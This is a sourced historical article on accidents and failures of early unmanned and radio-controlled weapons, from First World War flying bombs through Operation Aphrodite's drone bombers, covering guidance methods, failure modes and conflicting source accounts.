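# Accidents and Failures of Early Unmanned and Remote-Controlled Weapons

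## How early unmanned weapons were guided, and what counts as a failure

An unmanned weapon is an aircraft, bomb or missile that flies to its target with nobody aboard. Armed forces began building them during the First World War, after the gyroscope (a spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way) made it possible to keep an aircraft steady without a pilot. Most early ones failed. In *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, a history from the US Air Force's Air University, Werrell (1985) counted 8 successes in 36 American launches during and just after the war. The Navy had one success in twelve of those launches, a flight of 1,000 yards.

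### From flying bombs to cruise missiles

The unmanned weapons of 1917 were small biplanes, called flying bombs or aerial torpedoes, designed to fly a set distance and then dive. The US Navy built one with the inventor Elmer Sperry, and the Army built a cheaper one, the Kettering Bug. Neither was used in combat. In the 1920s, Britain developed a similar weapon, the Larynx, which was faster than the fighters of its day.

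Radio control took longer to develop. On 15 September 1924 the US Navy flew a seaplane by radio through takeoff, manoeuvre and landing. *A Brief History of Early Unmanned Aircraft* (Keane and Carr, 2013) describes this as the first such flight. The work then lapsed for a decade until gunnery practice revived it. In January 1933 a British radio-controlled target survived two hours of Royal Navy anti-aircraft fire, and its cheaper successor, the Queen Bee, first flew by radio in 1934. The head of the US Navy saw the British targets in London and ordered something similar. Delmar Fahrney, who ran the American project, introduced the word "drone" in 1936 and was already suggesting that the Navy arm them.

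In the Second World War, Germany fired the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket at England and steered the Hs 293 glide bomb onto ships by radio. The US Navy fielded the TDR-1, a drone with a television camera, and the Bat, a glide bomb that homed by radar. *Looking Back*, an Air Force history office essay by Landis, recounts how American engineers then copied and improved the captured German designs. This work led to the Cold War's "winged missiles", such as the intercontinental Snark and the Hound Dog, which a B-52 bomber could release 700 miles from its target. Ballistic missiles, which coast to the target once the engine stops, took over much of the nuclear role, and a generation of smaller cruise missiles followed in the 1970s and 1980s.

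### Four ways of steering

Nearly all of these weapons share one mechanism, the autopilot. *Missile Control and Guidance Systems*, a chapter of the Cold War US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, divides it into four parts. A gyroscope provides a fixed line in space. A detector produces a small voltage when the missile turns away from that line. An amplifier and motor use the voltage to move the fins, which turn the missile back until the voltage drops to zero. Steering commands also depend on this loop. If a missile rolls upside down and the autopilot doesn't correct it, a command to turn right will turn it left.

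The weapon changes course only when a false error is deliberately fed into the control loop, which makes the fins move. Guidance methods differ in where that signal comes from.

A weapon with preset guidance follows settings that the crew make on its instruments before launch. V-1 crews set a compass for the heading, a barometer for the height and an air log (a small propeller that counts off miles as it turns) for the distance. In the V-2, a timer began tilting the rocket towards its target four seconds after launch and later shut off the fuel. The Navy textbook puts the V-1 in a separate class, "terrestrial reference", because its compass and barometer kept correcting it in flight. The difference matters little for explaining failures, because nobody could change the aim of either weapon after launch and nothing aboard checked its position against a map.

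Wind is the obvious source of error, because an air log measures distance through the air, which is itself moving. On 15 October 1927, a Larynx flew 112 miles at 193 mph and came down five miles off target. That flight would have taken about 35 minutes, so a 9 mph error in the wind forecast would account for the whole miss. Werrell writes that after more trials in Iraq in 1929, the Royal Air Force (RAF) concluded that accuracy depended mainly on weather information, and that beyond 100 miles such a weapon was suitable only for area targets.

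In radio command guidance, an operator watches the drone and the target, often from a control aircraft, and corrects the drone's course by sending signals that work its rudder and elevators through the autopilot's motors. Television let the operator see farther. In a US Navy demonstration in April 1942, a drone's camera picked up a destroyer eight miles ahead, with the control aircraft another 20 miles away, and the drone released a torpedo that passed under the ship as planned. But the operator makes all the decisions remotely, so the method depends on the radio link. The operator has to guess if the picture fails. Losing the link altogether leaves the drone with only its autopilot, which cannot direct it to the target. A simple receiver will also act on any signal of the right form, whoever sends it.

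A homing weapon steers by energy coming from its target. Its seeker measures the direction of that energy, and a computer converts changes in direction into fin movements. In active homing, the weapon carries its own radar transmitter. In semi-active homing, a ship or aircraft illuminates the target and the weapon follows the echo. A passive seeker follows heat, sound or radio waves that the target emits. Accuracy improves as the weapon gets closer, but the energy a seeker measures doesn't by itself identify the source. *Guidance and Control*, a later Navy textbook chapter, lists susceptibility to decoys as a disadvantage of passive homing, and a friendly or neutral ship can accidentally act as a decoy. The United States now addresses this problem partly through procedures. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, a "fire and forget"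 homing missile counts as only semi-autonomous if its users' procedures maximize the chance that only targets chosen by an operator are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Inertial guidance needs no outside signal. Accelerometers, in essence weights on springs, measure every push on the missile in three directions. Integrating acceleration over time gives speed, and integrating speed gives distance, so the missile continuously estimates its position and steers to cancel any difference from the planned path. The submarine-launched Poseidon and Trident missiles worked this way. Small errors accumulate, however. In the simplest case, a constant accelerometer error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An instrument that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high puts the missile 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten. Accelerometers also respond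 to gravity, so if their platform tilts slightly as the missile crosses the curved earth, they register a push that never happened, which adds to the error. The missile also steers towards fixed coordinates and cannot detect whether the target has moved.

Preset and inertial weapons neither send nor receive signals, so an enemy cannot jam them. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery states that no countermeasures existed against such self-contained systems, but that their accuracy was generally poor. Radio command and homing are more accurate but much easier to interfere with. Many later missiles therefore combined methods, such as inertial guidance for the long middle of the flight and homing at the end, and took on some of the weaknesses of each.

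### Failure, accident and miss

A weapon fails when it does not do what it was built to do, whether or not anyone is hurt. An accident is a failure that harms people or property other than the target, or easily could have. In March 1917 the British inventor A. M. Low showed senior officers a radio-controlled flying bomb that dived towards the spectators and hit the ground about three yards from him. That was an accident, even if no one was hurt. The Larynx that crashed into the Bristol Channel in July 1927 was a failure but, as far as is known, not an accident.

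Official terms are broader and not very consistent. The US military uses the term "mishap". SEBoK's *System Safety*, an engineering reference, quotes a definition from the standard MIL-STD-882E that includes damage to the equipment itself, so every crashed drone qualifies. Agencies tend to define such terms differently, and the Air Force Safety Center has compiled a guide to each agency's definitions for that reason.

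A weapon can miss its target without having failed. Engineers describe accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons fall. The other half land outside it even when they work properly. The RAF later estimated that a flying bomb would be accurate to 10 miles on a 200-mile flight in average weather. By that standard, the Larynx that landed five miles off target after flying 112 miles did about as well as expected.

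How much hangs on the definition is plain from the TDR-1's combat trial. The US Navy expended 46 of these drones against Japanese positions in the Solomon Islands in 1944. By Werrell's figures 17 never reached the target: mechanical problems stopped 9, television problems 5 and anti-aircraft fire 3. Keane and Carr report that of the 29 that did get there, 18 succeeded. So the trial produced 14 failures, or 17 with the ones the Japanese shot down, or 28 if arriving and achieving nothing counts as well. The Department of Defense would presumably include the three that were shot down, since its definition of failure covers enemy action along with human error, malfunctions, jamming and decoys. (That wording dates from 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.)

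### One crash, several causes

On 17 October 1918 the US Navy launched a pilotless seaplane with its distance gear set to 14,000 yards, about eight miles. The gear malfunctioned, and observers last saw the machine flying straight and level out over the ocean. A chase plane was supposed to follow it, but the ground crew was short-handed, so the chase pilot stayed to help with the launch and never caught up.

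Twelve days later, to avoid losing another flying bomb, the officer in charge gave the next one only two gallons of fuel so that it would come down where the crew could recover it. When the catapult fired, the fuel slid to the back of the nearly empty tank and the engine stalled. The crash destroyed the last of the Curtiss-built flying bombs.

The crash was an engine failure if one considers only the engine. It was also a human error, because somebody gave the order about the fuel, and arguably a design fault in the tank. Events twelve days earlier also make it a staffing problem. All of these descriptions are correct, so two historians counting crashes by cause could classify this one differently without either making a mistake.

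In *Crash Course*, a NASA study of accidents to remotely piloted aircraft, Merlin (2013) observes that most result from a series of events. In July 1974, a parachute failed to release from an unmanned scale model of the F-15 fighter, and the wind dragged the model nearly a quarter of a mile across the desert. The accident board blamed a crew chief who had assembled the release mechanism wrongly, an inspector who had missed the error, and the manufacturer, whose design allowed the wrong assembly. The least bad rule is to classify each case by the mechanism that ended the flight and list the decisions behind it separately.

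### The failure modes

A failure mode is a way a system can fail. Seven failure modes cover the cases from 1917 to the end of the Cold War reasonably well.

| Failure mode | What happens | Guidance most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | An engine, gyroscope, airframe or launcher breaks or works badly | All |
| Control loss | The weapon no longer obeys commands, for whatever technical reason | Radio command |
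| Interference | Another signal drowns or imitates the true one | Radio command, homing |
| Navigation error | The weapon flies well, to the wrong place | Preset, inertial |
| Misidentification | A seeker, computer or person takes one object for another | Homing |
| Operator error | Someone sets a wrong value, sends a wrong command or misreads a display | All, radio command above all |
| Unintended firing or detonation | A weapon launches or explodes when nobody meant it to | Independent of guidance |

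The rows overlap, since jamming that cuts a drone's radio link is both interference and control loss. Organizational causes have no row because they act through the others. For example, crews saw the 1918 machines fall out of the air because of bad aerodynamics, which Werrell traces partly to haste and a lack of testing.

### What the record leaves out

Evidence about these failures comes from test logs, which are the best source, and from mission reports, official histories and newspapers. Werrell prints launch records for some Cold War missiles, including the Snark and the Tomahawk, as appendices. Records for the earlier weapons are sparse and biased in particular ways.

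The wreckage of a flying bomb, a cheap machine built for a one-way trip, seldom explained the crash. Other flying bombs vanished. The RAF believed that the Larynx launched on 1 September 1927 completed its 100-mile course, but it lost the missile, so that success is partly an assumption. The people writing the reports also had programs to protect. After the Army's 1919 trials in Florida, where 10 of 14 launches failed, the officer in charge wrote a final report that avoided the issue and recommended better engines and larger gyroscopes.

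Secrecy also distorted accounts of these weapons. When an Army flying bomb came down near Xenia, Ohio, in October 1918, an officer told a farmer that the airman standing beside him had been flying it. Newspapers, by contrast, exaggerated what unmanned weapons could do. In an October 1915 headline, the New York Tribune described a gyroscope guiding an aerial torpedo for 100 miles. The Navy's first successful unmanned flight came more than two years later and covered 1,000 yards.

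Copying is another source of error. Keane and Carr give the Kettering Bug 8 successes in 36 flights, but in Werrell's breakdown those totals include the Navy's twelve tests. The Bug alone had 7 successes in 24 flights, which raises its success rate from 22 to 29 percent. Both of those histories date the Army's first order for 25 Bugs to 25 January 1918, while *Unmanned Aviation* dates it to 7 January. Such discrepancies make any percentage from the period less reliable than it looks.

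At Low's demonstration in 1917, the first machine crashed immediately, and a Major Gordon Bell exclaimed, "I could throw my bloody umbrella that far!" Werrell quotes the remark but gives no cause for the crash.

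## Operation Aphrodite, mission by mission

Operation Aphrodite was an American attempt to turn worn-out heavy bombers into radio-controlled flying bombs to use against German targets that ordinary bombs could not break. The US Army Air Forces flew it from eastern England between 4 August 1944 and 1 January 1945, and the US Navy ran a parallel project, Anvil, from an airfield the two services shared. The two projects sent out 19 aircraft, none of which destroyed its target, and four airmen died.

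The count of 19 comes from *Project Aphrodite*, a long account on the website B-17 Bomber Flying Fortress. It is more detailed than Werrell's official history, and the two disagree in several places.

### The scheme

The V-1 offensive against London began on 13 June 1944. Ten days later the headquarters of Carl Spaatz, who commanded the US Strategic Air Forces in Europe, ordered the Eighth Air Force to develop and test a flying bomb of its own. The first targets were four German V-weapon sites near the French coast, at Watten, Wizernes, Siracourt and Mimoyecques.

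Mechanics stripped about 5,000 pounds from each B-17 by removing its armour, guns, bomb gear, oxygen equipment and co-pilot's seat. They then wired radio receivers to the autopilot, added a radio altimeter to hold altitude, and strengthened the bomb bay with crossbeams. About seven tons of explosive went into the bomb bay and the rest into the forward fuselage. Werrell puts the load at 18,500 pounds, a little over nine tons, while others round it up to 20,000. Sources disagree about the type of explosive. The website says TNT, the American Air Museum says nitrostarch, and *Boeing BQ-7 Aphrodite*, a reference page on the type, says Torpex, a newer and more powerful mixture.

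The radio equipment could not control a takeoff, so two men, a pilot and a radio operator, flew the drone up to 2,000 feet. The control aircraft had left 45 minutes earlier to climb to 20,000 feet. The drone then flew a 50-mile square over Suffolk while the controller tested his commands. Once he had it under control, the crew armed the charge and parachuted out before the drone crossed the English coast. The controller steered it over the sea and dived it onto the target. A fighter went along to shoot the drone down if he lost control of it.

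Bailing out was itself dangerous because the escape hatch was small, sat just ahead of the left-hand engines and opened into a violent airflow. Mechanics enlarged the hatch on at least some of the drones and fitted a wind deflector in front of it.

Training began on 1 July. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit on every test flight, which was sensible but meant that the first attack was also the first time a drone flew with no one aboard. Conditions on the ground were not much safer. The unit first moved to Woodbridge, where it parked its loaded drones among pine trees. The airfield's extra-long runway served as an emergency strip for damaged bombers, which kept landing, some of them out of control. In mid-July the unit moved to the more remote airfield at Fersfield, officially for secrecy.

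### Two Azon sets, then Castor

The drones' radio control came from Azon, a bomb that its aimer could steer left and right as it fell, but without controlling where it landed along the line of flight. The name was short for "azimuth only". A bomber also has to climb, level off and dive, so the technicians put two Azon receivers in each drone, one to work the rudder and the other the elevator, both acting through the autopilot.

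This "double Azon" was a stopgap until better equipment arrived from the United States. The controller could not adjust the throttle and, on the first missions, had no television picture. He looked down from 15,000 or 20,000 feet at a bomber with white-painted upper surfaces and judged its position by eye. From that height, it is much easier to see whether an aircraft is left or right of its target than to judge its altitude. A shortage of radio frequencies also limited the unit to two drones at a time.

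After six losses in three days, the Army stopped for a month to install the new system, code-named Castor. A single receiver, the AN/ARW-1, replaced the two Azon sets. A television camera in the nose gave the controller a view ahead, and he could also read the drone's compass. A new altimeter let the drone descend to a preset height and stay there. To help the controller find the drone if he lost sight of it, it carried a radio beacon and a smoke generator that he could switch on by radio, and its upper surfaces were now yellow. The control aircraft flew at about the drone's height, a mile or two behind, and dropped back to six or seven miles for the final run.

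### Nineteen drones

The dates and aircraft in the table come from the website, and most of the miss distances come from Werrell. Werrell doesn't name the targets on 4 August, so matching his figures to particular drones requires some inference.

| Date | Target | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Aug 1944 | Watten | Height control failed; crashed near Gravelines | Enemy fire (probable) |
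| 4 Aug | Siracourt | Stalled and spun during the handover; pilot died | Control loss |
| 4 Aug | Wizernes | Disappeared into low cloud; overshot by 500 feet | Weather |
| 4 Aug | Mimoyecques | Fell 1,500 feet short | Unclear, possibly enemy fire |
| 6 Aug | Watten | Radio contact failed; fell into the sea | Control loss |
| 6 Aug | Watten | Circled Ipswich; fell into the sea | Control loss |
| 12 Aug | Mimoyecques (Navy) | Blew up over Suffolk; both crew died | Premature explosion |
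| 3 Sept | Heligoland (Navy) | Hit the neighbouring island | Poor television picture |
| 11 Sept | Heligoland | Pilot died baling out; drone fell just short | Enemy fire, after a bail-out death |
| 14 Sept | Hemmingstedt refinery | Missed | Weather |
| 14 Sept | Hemmingstedt refinery | Missed by 200 feet | Weather |
| 15 Oct | Heligoland | Anti-aircraft guns shot it down | Enemy fire |
| 15 Oct | Heligoland | Hit a town a quarter of a mile from the target | Unclear |
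| 30 Oct | Heligoland | Would not descend; crashed in Sweden | Control loss |
| 30 Oct | Heligoland | Would not turn or dive; lost over the North Sea | Control loss |
| 5 Dec | Herford rail yard | Cloud hid the yard; exploded outside another town | Weather |
| 5 Dec | Herford rail yard | Lost engine power, probably through icing | Weather |
| 1 Jan 1945 | Oldenburg power station | Crashed without exploding | Enemy fire |
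| 1 Jan | Oldenburg power station | Crashed and exploded a few miles away | Enemy fire (probable) |

By this count, control loss, enemy fire and weather account for five drones each. The new Castor radio seems to have helped, since two of the eleven Castor drones went out of control, compared with three of the six Azon drones. The numbers are small, but they fit the report on the first Castor flight, on 11 September, which described control as perfect for about 250 miles until anti-aircraft fire hit the drone ten seconds from Heligoland. Even with good radio control, the drones were easy targets because they flew straight and level at 2,000 feet.

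Several of these causes are open to dispute. Werrell writes that anti-aircraft fire destroyed one of the Herford drones, but according to the website, its controllers diverted it through a gap in the clouds to a target of opportunity. He also writes that one of the New Year's Day drones hit a residential area two miles beyond the power station, while according to the website it crashed in a field on the edge of the town.

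Sources also disagree on the number of missions. *Boeing BQ-7 Aphrodite* gives 15, while the 388th Bomb Group Association, the parent unit's veterans' group, gives 19. The association's figure equals the number of drones, so it may be counting each drone as a mission. The figure of 15 may come from the bomb group's own numbering. The group's intelligence report for 30 October lists that day as mission 13, and two more days of attacks would bring the total to 15.

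### The first day

The second drone on 4 August malfunctioned when Lieutenant John Fisher tried to hand it over to radio control. Each time he switched over, the nose rose. He levelled the bomber twice and tried again, but on the third attempt it climbed until it stalled and fell into a spin. Aircrew Remembered's *562nd Bombardment Squadron (Detachment), B-17F 42-39835, 1st Lt. John W. Fisher Jr* instead describes the fault as an autopilot that kept disengaging. Both accounts could be right if the autopilot was disengaging from the elevator, but nobody recovered enough of the aircraft to tell.

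The other man aboard, Elmer Most, caught his parachute in the escape hatch but survived. Fisher is thought to have pushed him free and gone back to the controls. Fisher either stayed in the cockpit or jumped too late, and the bomber exploded in a wood at Sudbourne, leaving a crater about 30 metres across and scattering oak trunks. Searchers found no trace of him. The US agency responsible for missing servicemen has since commissioned archaeologists to look for his remains.

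War History Online reports that a pilot and a flight engineer died that day and that there was a crater at Orford. The crew list shows only Fisher's death, and Orford is the village next to Sudbourne, so War History Online appears to be describing the same crash but counting one death too many.

The Wizernes drone reached its target area, but the controller lost sight of it in low cloud and misjudged the effect of the elevator command, and the drone came down beyond the site. Germans who examined the wreck of the Watten drone found a huge crater, no bodies and no machine guns, but still took it for an ordinary bomber.

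### The drone over Ipswich and the drone in Sweden

Two days later the unit tried to hit Watten again. The first drone lost radio contact on its way to the enemy coast and fell into the sea. The second, ten minutes behind it, began turning left and did not stop. According to Historic Wings (2012), it circled the port of Ipswich for several minutes, fully armed, before it crashed into the sea.

The crew had already parachuted out as planned, so nobody was aboard to take over. The controllers couldn't blow up the aircraft either, because the drones had no remote detonator. Escort fighters could have shot it down, but that would have risked setting off nine tons of armed explosive over a town. The aircraft circled instead of falling, presumably because the autopilot was still holding it up while the rudder held it in the turn, and by luck it crashed in the sea.

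This was probably the B-17 serial number 42-31394, which American Air Museum's *42-31394 Aphrodite* records as going out of control and crashing off the Suffolk coast. It is unclear whether two or three drones were lost that day. Werrell writes that one crashed in England and the other in the North Sea, but the museum's mission record and Historic Wings both list three sent and lost. The crew list names the men and serial numbers for only two, and the third may be the Watten drone of 4 August, entered again under the wrong date. However, the museum's record also lists six men returning to duty, which would fit three crews.

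The 30 October attack on Heligoland produced an even longer runaway. According to the group's intelligence report, which a reader quotes at B-17 Bomber Flying Fortress' *B-17 42-30066 / Mugwump aka Rum Boogie II*, the first trouble came about forty miles from the start of the final run, when the drone stopped responding to the "down" command. The controllers could still turn it but could not dive it onto a target. They continued to the starting point, failed to restore the command, and at 13:23 pointed the drone south-east towards central Germany at 1,500 feet and let it go.

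The drone came down near Trollhättan in Sweden, roughly 330 miles north-east of Heligoland, and exploded on a farm. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 144283* attributes the crash to lack of fuel. The bomber had been aimed at central Germany, and its turn of about 100 degrees remains unexplained. The Swedes assumed it was a damaged American bomber trying to reach neutral territory and reported that its crew had bailed out over Denmark. Werrell lists one of the day's drones as disappearing over Germany, where its controllers had sent it.

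In this case, the controllers still had some choice after losing partial control. They knew that the descent command had failed, still had some steering, and chose to release an armed bomber over a continent although they had no means of ending its flight.

According to the same report, as quoted at B-17 Bomber Flying Fortress' *B-17 42-3438*, the second drone's controls failed on the way out, came back, and failed again as it turned for the final run. The drone settled on a heading slightly west of north and did not respond to any command to turn or dive. The control aircraft followed for a while and turned back at 13:58, leaving the drone flying out over the North Sea at 200 feet.

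### Project Anvil and the explosion of 12 August

The Navy, which used its TDR-1 drones in combat in the Solomons the same year, brought its own aircraft and electronics to Fersfield. Its flying bomb was a PB4Y-1, the naval version of the B-24 Liberator, with a television camera in the nose. Two Lockheed Venturas served as control aircraft.

Lieutenant Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. volunteered to fly the Navy's first Aphrodite mission, though he had already flown enough missions to go home. He was 29, the eldest son of a former ambassador to Britain and the brother of future president John F. Kennedy. Smithsonian magazine's *The Top-Secret World War II Mission That Killed Joseph P. Kennedy Jr* quotes a letter in which he told his parents that the new job was secret but not dangerous. He told a friend that the odds were 50-50 or better.

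Joe Kennedy Jr. took off at 17:52 on 12 August with Lieutenant Wilford Willy, bound for Mimoyecques. Someone had put broom handles in the empty gun turrets to fool the enemy. Muttitt's *Joe Kennedy Junior's Last Mission* gives the load as 21,170 pounds of Torpex in 374 boxes, plus six 100-pound charges of TNT. The American Air Museum gives 24,240 pounds of Torpex. If each box held 55 pounds, as on the Army's drones, the Torpex weighed 20,570 pounds, and the TNT brings the total to exactly 21,170. So the lower figure is probably right and already includes the TNT.

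Eighteen minutes after takeoff, Kennedy radioed "Spade Flush", the code for handing over control. Lieutenant Anderson, in the Ventura behind, began steering the drone with a small joystick. His television screen showed only static, so he relied on radar and on what the co-pilot of the reserve control aircraft could see. While he tested the controls, the drone strayed 12 miles off course towards the sea. He then put it into a gentle left turn. At 18:20, with Kennedy and his crewmate still aboard, the drone blew up in two detonations about a second apart.

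The explosion killed Kennedy and Willy instantly and damaged a photographic aircraft 300 feet away. Colonel Elliott Roosevelt, the president's son, was filming the flight. Nobody on the ground was hurt, though Muttitt's grandparents, who lived directly underneath, lost their ceilings and windows.

According to the JFK Library's *Joseph P Kennedy Jr*, nobody reached a final conclusion about the cause. *Project Aphrodite* says that later inquiries concluded that the cause was probably a fault in the electrical system, which the crew had switched on before they were due to jump. VPNAVY's *SAU-1 Mishap*, an entry on a naval aviation website, suggests either faulty wiring or FM signals from a nearby transmitter.

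The timing of the explosion helps distinguish between these explanations. Muttitt writes that the bomber exploded as soon as it carried out the controller's test turn, which would suggest that the radio command set it off. But Naval History and Heritage Command's *The First Kennedy Brother* puts the explosion two minutes after the turn. A delay of that length fits a slow electrical fault better than a single stray pulse. In Blythburgh Village Website's *Witness to the First Kennedy Tragedy*, Muttitt also recalls watching from his garden, aged nine, and seeing a thin trail of smoke from the rear of the weapons bay just before the blast. This too fits a slow fault better, but he wrote his account in 1995, more than fifty years later, and the smoke may not have come from a fire.

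It is also unclear whether the charge was armed. Crews on the Army's drones armed theirs just before jumping. Kennedy and Willy were still waiting for the signal to jump, so either they had armed the charge early, in which case an ordinary short circuit might have set it off, or it exploded unarmed, which means the safety arrangements had failed as well.

An electronics officer, Earl Olsen, reportedly warned Kennedy that the aircraft was not safe to fly, and Kennedy went anyway. The evidence is weak. The Exasperated Historian's *Earl Olsen*, a short online biography, describes a warning about a possible mechanical issue, not quite the electrical fault suspected in later accounts. A warning from Olsen would support the wiring explanation but not prove it.

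### The wrong island

The Allies had captured the large V-weapon sites by the time the Navy tried again, so the Navy chose the submarine base at Heligoland, a German island in the North Sea. Lieutenant Ralph Spalding took the second Liberator up from Fersfield, set the radio control and parachuted out. The drone crossed the sea under radio control and dived, but the controller, working from a poor television picture, had mistaken the neighbouring island of Düne for Heligoland. The explosion wrecked houses more than half a mile from the impact.

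The drone followed its controller's commands exactly, but he misidentified the target, in part because the camera gave him too little information. Werrell reports that the drone destroyed some German facilities, but not the target.

The American Air Museum dates this flight to 3 September, as does the Navy's aviation chronology, in a copy at HistoryCentral. Werrell's date of 12 August, the day Kennedy died, is almost certainly wrong. It would also be odd for the Navy to launch a second drone hours after the first had exploded for unknown reasons. The museum lists the load as 10.585 tons, which is again 21,170 pounds.

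A third project at Fersfield, "Batty", also had trouble with television. An operator in a B-17 steered 2,000-pound glide bombs using pictures from a camera in the nose of each bomb. Over Le Havre on 13 August, the pictures were too weak for accurate steering, and both bombs missed. A week later, at La Pallice, a camera shutter closed as the first bomb left the aircraft, and the second bomb went into a spin.

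### Bail-outs and captured drones

Castor did not make the jump safer. On 11 September Lieutenant Richard Lindahl broke his neck as he left his drone, apparently because he had not attached a parachute strap properly. He was the fourth of the 37 men on the crew list to die on these missions, or about one in nine. Enemy action caused none of the four deaths.

On 27 October Spaatz's headquarters ordered the remaining drones to be used against industrial targets in German cities. That meant longer flights over defended territory, so mechanics added a radio-controlled throttle. This allowed the drone to cross this territory at 10,000 feet and descend to about 300 feet for the attack. It could not safely fly higher because the control system for the engines' superchargers tended to ice up.

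The Germans also began to recover drones. One of the Herford drones landed more or less intact on 5 December, and the escort fighters failed to destroy it with gunfire. According to one report, it later blew up and killed some of the soldiers examining it. On New Year's Day another drone crashed outside Oldenburg without exploding, and the escorts didn't notice. Luftwaffe experts recovered much of its radio and guidance equipment. *Project Aphrodite* also claims, based on German records, that the Germans never recognized any of the attacks as drone attacks, but this is hard to reconcile with the equipment they recovered at Oldenburg.

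### Spaatz's halt order

On 27 January 1945 Spaatz sent an urgent message to James Doolittle, commander of the Eighth Air Force. Hurlburt Field's *Week in History aug 7* (2013) quotes it: "Aphrodite babies must not be launched against the enemy until further orders."

Werrell gives two reasons. The weapon conflicted with the American doctrine of precision bombing and, more importantly, it did not work. It was too sensitive to weather, too easy to shoot down and too inaccurate. A report on the project asked for more radio frequencies, more controls, more instruments and a remote detonator, requests that match fairly well what had gone wrong. Doolittle thought the whole scheme was a bad idea. Werrell concludes that Aphrodite failed as a precision weapon and became a poor terror weapon.

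The date of the order suggests that British objections were another reason for it. In November the Americans had proposed launching drones from mainland Europe against industrial targets. The British feared that Germany would retaliate against London, which was already under V-2 attack. They agreed reluctantly on 15 January but withdrew their consent eleven days later, the day before Spaatz's message. The technical case for stopping had been just as strong in October, so the British objection probably determined when the launches stopped, though they might have stopped eventually without it.

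The Army Air Forces still considered using the drones in the Pacific, but there was too little radar there to guide them, and an American copy of the V-1 looked more promising. On 29 March President Roosevelt asked Churchill to let the attacks resume, this time against the Ruhr. Churchill consented with many misgivings. Roosevelt died two weeks later, Germany was collapsing, and the project closed on 27 April without launching another drone.

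## Crashes at launch and failures of engine and autopilot

The Aphrodite bombers carried two men because their radio equipment could not handle a takeoff. Earlier flying bombs had to take off with nobody at the controls, and many never got properly into the air. Werrell counts 8 successes in 36 launches, though the standard for a success was not high. The Navy-Sperry flying bomb succeeded in 1 of 12 launches. The Army's Kettering Bug succeeded in 2 of 6 at Dayton, Ohio, 1 of 4 at Amityville on Long Island, and 4 of 14 at Carlstrom Field in Florida.

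### The jolt of takeoff

From September 1917, Navy pilots made more than 100 flights in Curtiss N-9 seaplanes fitted with Sperry's automatic controls. The pilot took off from the water, watched the mechanism fly the course until it signalled the dive, and then flew home. These flights showed that the controls could fly an aircraft already in the air, but they did not test automatic takeoff, because a pilot handled every takeoff. In October the Navy ordered five faster, purpose-built flying bombs.

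Takeoffs upset the heading control, which depended on a gyroscope. A twisting force τ on a spinning wheel with angular momentum L makes its axis swing at a rate of τ/L, and the axis stays in its new position when the force stops. A bumpy takeoff run presses hard on the bearings of the gyroscope's frame, and friction in them can produce this twisting force. The autopilot then steadily holds the wrong heading. An error of three degrees puts a weapon 2.6 miles off course after 50 miles.

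So the Navy tried catapults, which replaced the bumpy run with a single hard push. The first three attempts, in November and December 1917, all failed, the third because of engine trouble. In January two bombs flew briefly and crashed, which cast doubt on both the catapult and the aircraft. Carl Norden, later known for his bombsight, designed a new catapult. In August 1918 a bomb on it lifted the front wheel of its dolly (the wheeled cradle that carried it) off the track and was wrecked. In September an electrical failure brought down another, and two more went out of control after about 300 and 500 feet.

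The last Curtiss bomb stalled on the catapult because its tank was nearly empty. With a full tank, the catapult's jolt would hardly have mattered. Werrell describes 13 pilotless launches but gives a total of 12, which probably leaves out the N-9 that disappeared over the ocean on 17 October.

Sperry also tested a flying bomb without launching it. He mounted it above a Marmon car with an aircraft engine and drove it along the Long Island Parkway at 75 to 80 mph, as a sort of open-air wind tunnel. He considered launching it from the car but could not find a long enough straight road. The team then tried a straight stretch of the Long Island Railroad, but the car came off the rails even with flanged wheels.

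### Airframes that would not fly straight

Lawrence Sperry, the inventor's son, tested whether the flying bomb could fly by putting skis on one and taking off from the ice of Great South Bay on 6 February 1918. That flight went well, but the next day the aircraft crashed at lift-off and was a total loss, though Sperry was unhurt. Further piloted flights exposed two faults. The aircraft was unstable in pitch, so the builders lengthened the fuselage by two feet to give the tail more leverage. The controls, which suited the N-9, also did not suit this more responsive aircraft.

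The second fault involves the autopilot's gain, which is the amount of rudder or elevator movement it applies for a given error. A gain that gently corrects a sluggish aircraft can swing the nose of a more responsive one past the correct heading before the rudder comes back. The autopilot then corrects the other way and overshoots again. If each swing is larger than the last, the aircraft goes out of control even though every part is working as built. This may be what happened to the two bombs lost in September, but Werrell gives no cause for either. The problem persisted long afterwards. Merlin describes a growing roll oscillation in a remotely piloted aircraft whose control system had too much gain. Its engineers had relied on an inadequate mathematical model and overestimated their safety margin.

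The Bug's designers relied more on the shape of the aircraft. It had no ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. Instead, its wings sloped upwards by 10 degrees, as Orville Wright had recommended. When such an aircraft drops a wing, it slips towards that side, the lower wing meets the air at a steeper angle, and the extra lift raises it again. This keeps the aircraft roughly level but does not hold its heading.

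On 2 October 1918 a Bug flew for nine seconds. Two days later another flew in wide circles for 45 minutes, covering more than 60 miles before it crashed at Xenia, 20 to 25 miles from its starting point. An Army officer falsely claimed that this Bug had a pilot. Its engine and airframe kept working, and only the steering failed. Two more Bugs crashed in the middle of the month, and on 22 October one flew 500 yards. Werrell calls this "another successful flight", so the other success at Dayton must have been either the nine-second flight or the 45-minute one.

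In the Florida trials of 1919, the first five Bugs crashed during or immediately after launch. Of the four that counted as successes, three flew about two miles or less. The fourth covered 16 miles before engine trouble brought it down.

Circling remained a hazard because a weapon that flies in a circle comes back towards the people who launched it. A bomb from the Naval Aircraft Factory circled for 20 minutes in November 1920. In a successful test in June 1977, the Navy fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a torpedo-tube launcher specifically to demonstrate "anticircular run capability", the term used in the test record.

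A pilot corrects small faults of this kind without much thought, holding a little rudder against a badly rigged wing or throttling back when the engine runs rough. A pilotless aircraft could correct only the errors that its designers had foreseen and its instruments could measure. In June 1944 a Spitfire pilot, K. Collis, took advantage of this by flying alongside a V-1, putting his wing under the missile's and tipping it over. That upset its gyroscope, and the V-1 crashed. Four days later another pilot did the same using only the disturbed air behind his Tempest, though a pilot on board could probably have recovered in both cases.

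### The Larynx and the General Motors A-1

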